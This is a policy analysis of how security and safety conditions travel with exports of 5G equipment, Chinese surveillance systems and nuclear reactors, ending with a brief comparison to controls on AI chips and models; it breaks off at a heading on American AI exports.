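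Malaysia has both Western and Chinese 5G equipment. In July 2021 a state-owned company gave Ericsson the contract for a single national 5G network, worth about 11 billion ringgit ($2.6 billion). Christie and colleagues saw this as a major shift away from Huawei. But a later government wanted competition and licensed a second network. Its operator, U Mobile, chose Huawei and ZTE in 2025, after American and European diplomats had warned Malaysia about Chinese suppliers. Phones work on both networks because both follow the same standard. Hedging this way with television systems or rail gauges would have meant paying for two sets of receivers or trains.

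Hungary signed a major 5G agreement with Huawei in October 2021, although it belongs to both NATO and the EU. Its government argued that Huawei's equipment was good, that the country needed it to compete, and that nobody had produced evidence of spying. Hungary had much the same formal ties to Washington as Poland, which Christie and colleagues classify as having a full ban. The two governments differed in how much they valued relations with China, which alliance membership alone does not predict.

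### What removal would cost

GSMA's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (July 2026) estimates that replacing equipment from high-risk suppliers across the EU would cost operators €30 billion to €40 billion. Paperjam notes that much of the equipment still works. Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reported that the chief executives of 17 operators used the upper figure in September to argue against the EU's plans.

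The European Commission had calculated a cost of €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, according to CybersecAsia, or between €10 billion and €13 billion in total. That is about a third of the industry's figure, but the Commission counted only mobile networks, while GSMA also included fixed lines and the cables and switches that carry traffic between cities. GSMA's estimate for mobile networks alone was €16 billion to €22 billion, according to ICT Business, which is less than twice the Commission's.

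GSMA represents the operators that would pay, and it relied on their data. In 2019 it had put the cost of replacing Chinese equipment across Europe as high as €55 billion, according to TechRadar's *EU's Huawei purge could cost taxpayers a staggering €40 billion*. But its new figure leaves out some costs, such as writing off equipment early. For mobile networks, the estimate is €30 to €42 per connection, or roughly €1 a month over three years. Most European customers can afford that, but it is a heavy bill for an operator that relied on Huawei and must compete with one that did not.

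Costs vary widely between operators. Drei, an Austrian operator with several thousand mobile sites, expects replacement to cost several hundred million euros and take several years, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an obvious interest in such warnings, but replacing radios at thousands of sites is bound to be slow.

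### Europe's restrictions in 2026

In January 2020, EU governments agreed on non-binding recommendations for 5G security, which included restricting high-risk suppliers and not depending on a single supplier. Sweden banned Chinese equipment from critical parts of its 5G networks, France gave operators permits to use it for only three to eight years, and Hungary continued to allow it.

In July 2024, Germany signed contracts with its three main operators. The operators promised to remove critical Chinese components from the core network by 2026 and to replace Chinese management software in the radio network by 2029. Rühlig calls the first promise purely symbolic, because the core already contained almost no Chinese equipment. The second requires no new hardware. The contracts may even have made stricter rules more expensive, since operators can now cite the contracts when they claim compensation.

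In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would make removal compulsory. Operators would have up to 36 months after a list of high-risk suppliers is published to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of mobile networks (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). The European Parliament shortened this to two years, while Spain wanted four (El Español, *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo para que las*, 2026). EU governments proposed letting the deadline vary with the level of risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*).

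The Commission also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. EU governments dropped that idea at the end of November because they feared Chinese economic retaliation, according to Politico reporting summarised in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026). They kept the power to exclude individual companies, so Huawei could still lose its place in European networks. The law was not yet final in early December.

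Germany may act sooner. *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois dans ses réseaux* (Semlali, 2026) reports that the country's network regulator is considering whether to class 5G base stations as especially sensitive for the first time, which could lead to a ban on Chinese ones. Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks.

### Britain's evaluation centre

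A government that distrusts a supplier can test its products instead of banning them. *Varieties of public-private co-governance on cybersecurity within the digital trade* (Huang, Deegan and colleagues) ranks government responses by how much they restrict a company. Testing and certification fall between leaving the market alone and closing it to the company, because the company can keep selling if it meets the requirements.

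Britain tried this for a decade. Huawei had supplied BT, the country's largest telecom company, since 2005. In 2010 it opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearances could examine the company's source code and hardware. Huawei owned and funded the centre. From 2014 a board led by Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, oversaw the work and published annual reports.

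The board's March 2019 report harshly criticised Huawei's engineering. In the software for one 4G base station, the centre had found 70 complete copies of four different versions of the same encryption library. If someone discovers a flaw in such a library, engineers have to fix every copy and can easily miss one. Rühlig cites the report's finding that Huawei was slow to correct its problems.

British security officials did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects, but that did not make the equipment safe. Any skilled attacker can exploit careless code, and a deliberate flaw is hard to recognise in a program with many accidental ones.

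The centre also had trouble confirming that the program it was examining was the one running on Huawei's equipment. Engineers write source code, which a computer converts into the binary code that runs on the equipment. To check that the two match, an inspector has to convert the source code again and compare the result with the binary in use. Huawei's process for building software was too untidy for the centre to do this reliably, so the centre might find every flaw in the source code without knowing what was running in British networks.

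Because of these problems, the board could offer only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment. The government nevertheless allowed Huawei in January 2020 to supply up to 35 percent of the 5G radio network, but none of the core. In July it banned new purchases and told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the changes to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

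The centre had not found a backdoor between January and July. The United States had stopped Huawei from buying chips made with American technology, and British officials concluded that they could not vouch for equipment redesigned around other chips. The centre's tests had helped the government decide how much Huawei equipment to accept, but they depended on a stable product, and American export controls forced the product to change. Washington and members of the governing party were also pressing for a ban, so the technical reason was probably not the only one.

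### NESAS, a test for every supplier

The British centre examined only one company, and few countries could afford to copy it. GSMA and 3GPP created a common alternative, the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which GSMA launched in 2019. It is an evaluation norm with two parts:

- Auditors examine how a supplier develops and maintains its products. They check, for example, how it controls changes to source code, handles reports of flaws and delivers updates.
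- An accredited laboratory tests a particular product against requirements that 3GPP wrote for that type of equipment. For a base station, it checks that the encryption works, that unused connections are closed, and that badly formed messages do not crash the software.

Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and ZTE have all used the scheme. Each had a commercial reason, because one widely accepted test is cheaper than a different one in every country, and operators can compare the results. In the compliance rule from section one, *d* was larger than *k* even without a penalty. Huawei and ZTE had another reason, since good results helped them argue that customers should judge their equipment by its quality. The norm spread to rival suppliers through an institution that Chinese and Western companies already belonged to, without either government imposing it on the other.

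NESAS tests much less than the British centre did. The laboratory checks a product against a list of requirements and does not normally search the source code for hidden functions. Its results apply only to the version it tested, and suppliers issue updates throughout a product's life. The auditors look at the process for making updates, which gives some confidence in later versions, but not much if the supplier intends to cheat. The test also does not cover how the operator configures the equipment.

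In July 2022, Germany's information security agency began certifying 5G components under a national scheme based on NESAS. According to German press reports that Rühlig cites, the agency found no technical evidence of backdoors in Huawei's components. Within a year the interior ministry was asking operators for a list of all their Huawei components, although many people had thought the agency's finding ended the dispute. By September 2023 the ministry was warning of "considerable structural dependencies on Huawei".

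The ministry took the test results into account, but it was worried about what Huawei might do later. A Chinese law of 2017 requires organisations to assist national intelligence work, and a company that maintains a network could receive an order long after its equipment has passed. Testing can raise the chance *π* of catching an existing flaw, but it cannot detect a future order. An urgent security update may also have to go out before any laboratory can examine it.

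Huawei's defenders reply that no company can meet this standard of proof, because none can demonstrate how it will behave in a future war. China's commerce ministry objected in April that the EU's draft law relied on a "highly subjective and arbitrary" idea of non-technical risk. Magenta, another Austrian operator, told Xinhua that security requirements, controls and objective certification should decide the matter. Huawei's defenders have a point about consistency, since American suppliers also have to obey their government. But a government that depends on a network in wartime has to consider the supplier's home country, and good test results do not reduce that dependence.

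The draft EU law would determine whether a supplier is trusted before any testing. TechInformed reports that work on a European certification scheme for 5G is due to resume, but testing bodies would not be allowed to certify products from high-risk suppliers. Huawei could therefore be ineligible for a European certificate even if it passed every test in NESAS.

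## Surveillance systems sold to foreign governments

Governments that worried about Huawei's 5G equipment feared what China might do to their networks. With surveillance systems, critics worry more that a government that installs Chinese cameras and software will begin to police its citizens as China does. If the critics are right, a technology can bring political practices with it, and safety norms might spread the same way.

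### What a "safe city" contains

Huawei, the largest supplier, calls its system a "safe city". *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) describes a platform that combines criminal records and other government databases with live camera feeds. Software compares faces and number plates in the video with stored records and can alert officers in a command centre when it finds a match. Some contracts include technical advice as well as equipment.

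Greitens's team found Chinese platforms of this kind in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. Huawei claimed more than 100, but it had a commercial reason to overstate the number. In November 2018 the Philippines agreed to buy a system with 12,000 cameras for nearly $400 million. China Eximbank, which also financed Kenya's railway, offered to lend 94 percent of the cost. The two sides aimed to cut crime by 15 percent.

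The product determines how many cameras a police force can watch, which databases it can search together, and whether it can recognise faces. The buyer decides whose photographs to load, where to put the cameras, how long to keep recordings, and whether an officer needs a judge's permission to search them. A government can put any supplier's cameras in places where the political opposition is concentrated, as IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that Mozambique did.

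Buyers also use the same equipment differently. Some of Huawei's network equipment can inspect and block internet traffic. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) cites research that found such devices in 72 countries, and evidence that they were used for censorship in at least 18.

A contract can control conduct more directly than the equipment does. According to Carter and Carter, Huawei's contract in Mauritius required the police and Mauritius Telecom to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked about the safe city project. This lowers *π*, the chance that an outside check detects a breach.

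### Who buys from whom

The 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, lists international sales of facial-recognition AI and related surveillance technology. They started with the sources behind an earlier report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, then searched company websites and news reports and checked each deal by hand. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

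China accounted for 15 percent of the surveillance AI deals. Among the 100 largest economies, autocracies and weak democracies made an average of 8.5 deals each. Of these, 2.2 were with China and 0.8 with the United States, so most were with suppliers outside China. Mature democracies made more deals overall, with an average of 18.2 each.

Raw counts can mislead, because rich countries buy more technology of every kind and large exporters sell more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robots, drones and genomic products. They calculated

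*D = (C₁ − C₀) − (R₁ − R₀)*

where *C₁* is the chance that China sells surveillance AI to a given country and *C₀* the chance that it sells that country another frontier product. *R₁* and *R₀* are the same chances for other exporters. If China simply sold more of everything, *D* would be zero. They also adjusted for distance and the size of both economies.

They made a similar comparison to find out whether each exporter favours autocracies and weak democracies. For unrest, they looked only at Chinese surveillance AI and checked whether each of those countries was more likely to buy in years when it had more unrest, after allowing for changes that affected all of them in a given year. The table gives the main estimates, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

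| Comparison | Estimate, in percentage points | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| China's advantage in selling surveillance AI (*D*) | 47.4 | 42 to 53 |
| China's bias towards autocracies and weak democracies | 22.2 | 2 to 42 |
| The American bias towards the same countries | −1.5 | −17 to 14 |
| Rise in those countries' chance of buying from China when unrest is one standard deviation higher | 7.3 | −1 to 15 |
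| The same, allowing for each country's own trend | 9.4 | 0 to 19 |

China's advantage in this technology is large and fairly certain. Its bias towards selling to autocracies is less certain, because it could be anywhere from trivial to very large, and the Chinese and American ranges overlap. But the bias is specific to surveillance AI, since China sold other frontier products to democracies and autocracies almost equally.

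The comparison also mixes customs records for other technologies, in categories broad enough to include steam turbines, with AI deals drawn largely from company announcements. American companies may not announce their sales to autocracies. Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their comparisons between China and other exporters without the United States, which supports their estimates for China. The American bias toward selling to autocracies could still be higher than estimated.

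The results for unrest are suggestive but not conclusive. Autocracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, with no significant rise in the years around them. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and autocracies did not buy more American surveillance AI or other Chinese frontier technology in those years. But the measure of unrest comes from a database of news events that includes demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. The data are also annual, so they don't show whether the unrest or the purchase came first. If a government signed a contract in January and protests began in June, the purchase still counts as one made in a year of unrest.

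### Does the technology change the government?

Elections became less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. For each standard deviation of extra purchases, an index of electoral quality fell by about 0.56, nearly as much as the typical difference between such countries. Surveillance may have helped these governments weaken elections, or governments already planning to tighten control may have bought the technology as part of that plan.

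Beraja and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and several of their results support it. Governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Chinese spending on infrastructure did not rise in those years, so the purchases do not seem to result from greater Chinese attention in general. The strongest evidence is that electoral quality fell by a similar amount where such governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less certain. If Chinese products spread Chinese political practices, American products should have had a different effect.

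One result fits the idea that the technology entrenches autocrats. Of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. But if the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

Carter and Carter offer better evidence that the technology has an effect of its own. They studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they used countries without one to predict how digital repression would have developed without it. They fitted the prediction to at least five years of data from before the project, and treated any later gap between predicted and actual repression as Huawei's effect.

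In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each rose by 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of that gap. Democracies showed no clear or consistent effect. Other Chinese aid and arms had no similar effect, nor did the general spread of internet access.

The contrast between autocracies and democracies is weaker for social media monitoring than for the other measures. For projects worth at least $250,000, the estimated increase was 0.275 in autocracies and 0.205 in democracies, and the range for democracies only just includes zero. The scores also come from experts' judgements.

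A harder problem is that a president who decides to silence opponents may buy equipment to do it. Repression would then rise after the purchase even if the equipment contributed nothing. Carter and Carter adjust for protests, coups and elections, but nobody can measure a leader's intentions directly. They also do not show what the same governments would have done with another company's equipment.

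Both explanations are probably partly right. Governments that want more control look for surveillance tools, and the tools help them where courts and journalists cannot stop the governments. In Uganda, police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni, and reportedly had Huawei engineers help them use it. Huawei denied this. Uganda's constitution guaranteed privacy, but the government ignored that guarantee and later passed laws that gave it more freedom to monitor people.

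Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects in Carter and Carter's data. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020 after the president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other government offices. Several senior officials resigned, and the president closed the unit. Costa Rica had prosecutors who could enforce a safety norm against the government, so enforcement did not depend on a supplier.

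Training passes on political practices more directly than selling cameras does, because it concerns the decisions that the product leaves to its users. *China's Foreign Police Training*, a 2025 paper by Kardon and two colleagues, counts nearly 900 courses that China gave to police and security forces from at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. That is far more countries than Greitens found using Chinese platforms. But attendance does not show what officers did when they went home, and some of the training may concern ordinary crime.

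### What buyers want

Greitens found that countries with high crime rates or strategic importance to China were more likely to buy Chinese platforms. A country's level of democracy made little difference, and buyers included France, Germany, Laos and Saudi Arabia. Carter and Carter likewise found no preference for autocracies once they adjusted for other factors. Huawei's projects went mainly to populous and poorer countries, and to those that already received Chinese aid.

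These findings differ from the bias in the trade study partly because the studies measured different things. Greitens counted countries with a police platform. About 90 percent of the Huawei projects by value involved communications, including ordinary telecom equipment that democracies and autocracies both need. The trade study focused on facial recognition, which has more obvious uses against protesters.

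Officials can justify buying surveillance systems as a way to fight crime, and often they mean it, but the systems may not reduce crime. A study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, described by IPS, found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on them, but found no compelling evidence that terrorism or serious crime had fallen. It also found such systems in Zambia and Senegal, which, according to the study, face neither terrorism nor serious crime problems. Greitens points out that the same system can help police catch thieves and help a government follow its opponents, so evidence that a system reduces crime would not rule out its political use.

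Chinese politics also affected the supply side of this market and helped determine which products were available and how well they worked. Chinese police forces bought facial recognition partly to suppress unrest, and their contracts gave companies money and large amounts of video for training AI. Companies that won those contracts became more likely to export, according to earlier work by Beraja and colleagues.

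There is less evidence that Beijing pushed foreign governments to buy these systems. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a review of earlier research, found no reports of such pressure. Most of the research it covered treated the quality of a country's government as the main influence on whether that country used the technology for repression. Cheap loans can make a purchase easier without pressure, as in the Philippines, but the trade study found no link between Chinese aid and purchases of surveillance AI.

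Sellers can impose a safety norm by refusing to sell. Of the 23 American companies in the trade study, three had announced restrictions: IBM by type of government, Microsoft on sales to police, and Google on sales to all governments. American sales already leaned towards democracies before the first restriction in 2018, so the restrictions do not explain that lean. A determined buyer also still has many other suppliers.

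Citizens of the buying countries have sometimes obtained stricter rules. Maltese citizens objected to facial recognition in a planned Huawei project, and American officials warned that the data could reach Beijing. The project's director then promised that Huawei would not operate the equipment and that the data would stay in Malta under a retention policy. In Serbia, campaigners challenged Belgrade's cameras under the country's data-protection law.

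### Facial recognition at the ITU

Chinese companies also tried to write international standards for these systems. In December 2019 the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) said the standards would let different companies' surveillance products work together.

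One proposal went beyond connecting cameras and called for a database of facial features, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, according to TechSpot's *Leaked documents show Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Like New IP, the proposal would have made a political choice part of a compatibility standard, because a manufacturer following it would have built the ability to sort people by skin colour into every system it sold.

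The ITU never adopted its draft standard for facial recognition. The draft, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), entered the work programme that November. In March 2020 the ITU moved it to the approval process for subjects with policy or regulatory implications, which gives governments a larger formal role. In April 2021 the group working on the draft agreed to stop.

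Less controversial surveillance standards did pass. In May 2019 the ITU approved *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), which covers searching video, detecting events and predicting what may happen next. In the same month that work on facial recognition stopped, the responsible study group submitted three more texts for approval, on software-defined cameras, processing video near the camera, and testing surveillance networks (ITU, 2021). A proposal on vehicle recognition in video surveillance was still under study in the period that began in 2025.

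It is much less clear that other countries turned any of these standards into policy. Richard Wingfield of the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital told the Financial Times that African states tend to go along with ITU proposals because they lack the resources to write their own. His comment describes a general habit rather than a law in any particular country. No government could have adopted an ITU standard for facial recognition, because the ITU never finished one. By 2019, Chinese companies had already sold their platforms in at least 80 countries without such a standard.

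## Nuclear reactors sold with inspection conditions

Governments that export nuclear reactors make buyers accept rules, whereas companies that sold surveillance systems left most decisions about their use to the buyer. The rules exist because the technology that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, and their reactors took different fuel, yet both came to ask buyers for similar promises and to rely on the same inspectors.

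### What inspectors can count

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent, but most of the work comes in the early steps. For each atom of uranium-235 it keeps, a plant has removed about 120 of the 139 other atoms by the time it reaches 5 percent, and 135 by the time it reaches 20 percent.

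Plutonium forms inside the fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. A country that has a reactor but no enrichment or reprocessing plant therefore has little material it can use in a bomb.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Its inspectors calculate

*M = (B + R − S) − E*

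where *B* is the stock at the start of a period, *R* what arrived, *S* what left and *E* what they find at the end. *M* is the missing material, and it should be zero. At most power reactors this is fairly easy, because fuel comes in large numbered assemblies, and cameras and seals cover the time between visits.

A reprocessing plant handles plutonium in liquids and powders, so its staff have to measure it, and every measurement has some error. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year with an error of 1 percent, 80 kilograms could go missing without showing up in the measurements. The IAEA assumes 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Suppliers have therefore been far more willing to sell reactors than reprocessing plants.

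### The American agreement

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with the buyer's government before an American company can export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists the promises that a country without nuclear weapons must make. It must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers. It must also promise to protect American supplies from theft and not to use them for explosives or any military purpose. It needs American consent to transfer, enrich or reprocess them.

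Safeguards on the American items continue permanently, even after the agreement expires. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United States can demand the return of those items and any plutonium the reactor made.

The president must determine that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk, and the State Department writes an assessment of whether it could help the buyer get a bomb. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement. If the agreement meets all the legal requirements, it takes effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it, which usually means overriding a veto. If the president waives a requirement, Congress has to approve the agreement.

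The agreement permits trade, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license exports, so the United States can stop later deliveries. In the compliance rule *d + π·m > k*, IAEA inspections raise *π*, the chance of catching a breach. The penalty *m* is large because a buyer could lose the fuel for a power station that cost billions.

Congress can add its own conditions. It approved an agreement with China in 1985 but blocked export licences until the president had certified that China would use the supplies peacefully and had reported on its nonproliferation policies. President Clinton did so in January 1998. By then China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and had agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran. China had other reasons to join the treaty, but American negotiators had pressed for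 the promise on Iran as one condition for allowing the exports.

### Soviet reactors and spent fuel

The Soviet Union helped China's weapons programme in the 1950s, then withdrew, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Moscow did not want this to happen again, so when it sold power reactors to its Eastern European allies, it kept enrichment and reprocessing at home, supplied the fuel, and took back the spent fuel, with the plutonium in it, after a few years of cooling. Finland, which was not a Soviet ally, sent spent fuel back from its Soviet-designed reactors at Loviisa until 1996. Russia made a similar arrangement with Iran in 2005 for the reactor at Bushehr.

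This method left inspectors less to watch. It also benefited the seller, because a buyer that could not make its own fuel had to keep buying it. Soviet fuel assemblies were hexagonal and most Western ones were square, so a rival company had to design a new product before it could compete. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, still prefers contracts that include fuel for the life of the reactor, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy group.

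But taking back fuel gives a supplier control over only the reactors it has sold. In 1985 the Soviet Union persuaded North Korea to join the NPT by promising it power reactors, which the Soviets never delivered. North Korea later made plutonium for bombs in a reactor it had built itself.

### India's test and the suppliers' agreement

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The IAEA had no right to inspect the reactor, so neither supplier had a reliable way to see what India was doing with the plutonium.

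The following year, seven supplier governments began meeting in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. By 1978 a larger group, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had published common export guidelines. Buyers of listed equipment or material had to promise to accept IAEA safeguards on it, protect it, pass it on only under the same conditions, and never use it to make explosives. Suppliers agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

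When all sellers require inspections, none loses a sale to a rival with looser conditions. In the first section's example, a country with no neighbours on either standard and no loan scores A at 6 and B at 5. Suppose the buyer takes 2 points off for an inspection condition. If only A's seller insists on it, A falls to 4 and loses the sale. If both sellers insist, the scores are 4 and 3, and A still wins. According to McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, one purpose of the guidelines is to stop suppliers from competing by minimising their controls. Both superpowers also expected to be less safe if more countries had nuclear weapons, so each had a reason to keep the bargain even when relations were bad.

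The 1978 guidelines covered only what a supplier exported, so a buyer could open an imported reactor to inspectors and run another one without them. American law had required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, called full-scope safeguards, since 1978, but other exporters could still offer easier terms. Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War, and in 1992 the Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

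Iraq already had full-scope safeguards, so the new condition would not have stopped its weapons program. Inspectors checked the material Iraq declared while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit research sites and uranium mines, take environmental samples over wide areas, and ask to enter places the government has not declared. The Arms Control Association counts 144 states that have ratified such a protocol. In 2011 the Suppliers Group made the protocol, or a comparable arrangement approved by the IAEA's board, a condition for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

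### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates signed a section 123 agreement with the United States in May 2009 that went beyond what American law required. American officials later called it the "gold standard". Saudi Arabia signed a much looser agreement in July 2026.

| Subject | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible up to 5 percent after a two-year joint study, and up to 20 percent after a second study |
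| Reprocessing | Renounced | Needs American consent |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Not required |
| Extra inspections | Wherever the protocol allows | Only at sites of American-Saudi cooperation |

The UAE bought its four reactors from South Korea, but the design contained American technology, so the sale needed American approval. A country that supplies one important part can therefore attach conditions to another country's export.

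Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade over a nuclear cooperation agreement. The talks stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. In 2018 its crown prince said the country would build a nuclear bomb if Iran did. Saudi Arabia also sought other suppliers, asking Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors. The Trump administration dropped both U.S. demands. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the resulting agreement as the foundation of a "multi-billion-dollar partnership".

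A separate safeguards agreement partly replaces the protocol. IAEA inspectors could enter covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. PBS quoted the agency as willing to consider requests for such arrangements from the parties to a bilateral agreement. But the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, points out that inspectors would have no right to follow up evidence of secret work at other sites. Inspections in Iraq had the same gap, which matters more than the notice period.

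In early December the Senate was about to vote on blocking the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement, but the Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported that the resolution was unlikely to pass both houses. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement will take effect later that month. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could still restrict exports under the agreement, as Congress did with China.

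Supporters of the deal argue that Russia or China would otherwise sell Saudi Arabia nuclear technology with fewer safeguards. The Association replies that neither country has given the kingdom enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear energy. It adds that a company hoping to sell fuel for decades has little reason to help a customer produce it. These arguments are convincing on enrichment but less so on reactors, which Russia or China could sell without requiring the protocol.

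The concession may also spread. In a 30 November brief urging senators to reject the deal, the Arms Control Association warned that other suppliers could make similar exceptions for countries hostile to the United States. The UAE can ask for new terms because its agreement entitles it to conditions no worse than those of other countries in the region.

### Does competition weaken the conditions?

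*The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* (Miller and Volpe, 2022) describes how the United States dominated reactor exports in the 1960s, but Russia caught up and then overtook it after the Cold War. If buyers can play more suppliers off against one another, inspection conditions ought to loosen.

A study published by PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who work on Russia and its neighbours, compared the restrictions in 102 American and Russian nuclear cooperation agreements made since the end of the Cold War. It found that the two countries' terms had converged and had generally become stricter. The study covers written terms, not enforcement, and leaves out China's agreements. Stricter terms have also become easier for buyers to accept. Nearly every potential buyer has joined the NPT and already has full-scope safeguards, so requiring them adds no new obligation.

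The exceptions have mostly gone to strategic partners. Russia exported nuclear equipment to India, and China later exported it to Pakistan, although neither buyer had full-scope safeguards (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). In 2008 the United States persuaded the Suppliers Group to exempt India. Commercial rivalry alone does not explain these exceptions, because each of the three powers bent the rules for a country it wanted as a partner.

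A concession also does not guarantee sales. The Bush administration expected the agreement with India to bring orders for American reactors, but the Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since.

The shared nuclear institutions have survived a serious conflict between their members. In *Russia and the Global Nuclear Order*, Grajewski (2024) finds that Russia strengthened its role in them after invading Ukraine, although some people expected it to withdraw. It also challenged Western interpretations of the rules.

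### Reactor safety took another path

Safeguards are meant to stop a government from making weapons, and they do not make a reactor less likely to melt down. Safety rules for reactors spread mainly after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and mostly by means other than export contracts. The Soviet Union had never exported the type of reactor used at Chernobyl.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments had agreed treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond. In 1989 plant operators from both Cold War blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members send teams to review one another's plants. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, governments submit reports and question one another about them, but the convention sets no penalties. The European Union had more leverage and made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria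 agree to close old Soviet-designed reactors before it would admit them.

Peer review can work for safety because a meltdown badly hurts the reactor's owner, so the owner's own benefit *d* from following the rules is high. A government that secretly wants a bomb gains by breaking the rules, and peer review will not dissuade it. Safety still depends heavily on a competent national regulator, which a seller cannot supply with the reactor. Another analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) raised this concern about Chinese exports to countries new to nuclear power, and argued that Russia and China were putting strategic ties ahead of safety.

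### What AI shares with nuclear supply

AI resembles nuclear power most closely in its hardware and least in its models.

| Feature | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | A handful of countries export large reactors | Few companies can make the most advanced chips, but many develop models |
| Traceable material | Inspectors can count fuel assemblies and measure plutonium | Inspectors can count chips, but anyone can copy a model file |
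| Continuing supply | Most reactors need fresh fuel every year or two | A customer needs the operator's servers to use a hosted model, but not to run a downloaded one |
| Accepted inspector | The IAEA has treaty-based rights to inspect | No international body has comparable rights |

The IAEA's accounting equation would not work for an AI model, because copying a model, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves the original intact and *M* at zero. Chips are easier to track, and American conditions on AI chip exports rely on that. But a chip keeps working without fresh supplies from its maker, so a seller that discovers a breach has less to withhold than a fuel supplier does.

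Sellers have more control over hosted models, because they can cut off a customer the same day. Once a customer downloads an open-weight model, the seller no longer controls it, and a supplier group could only restrict future releases. The group would also need every capable developer to join. McGoldrick records that Pakistan and North Korea, both outside the Suppliers Group, passed nuclear technology to countries that wanted weapons.

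Inspection is the hardest part of the nuclear system to copy for AI. Government institutes have tested AI models jointly, but they have no power like the IAEA's to enter a site and check a country's declarations. The IAEA also knows what to look for, because countries agree on how serious a loss of eight kilograms of plutonium is. AI testers have no agreed measure of danger that is nearly as clear.

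## American AI exports and the conditions attached to them

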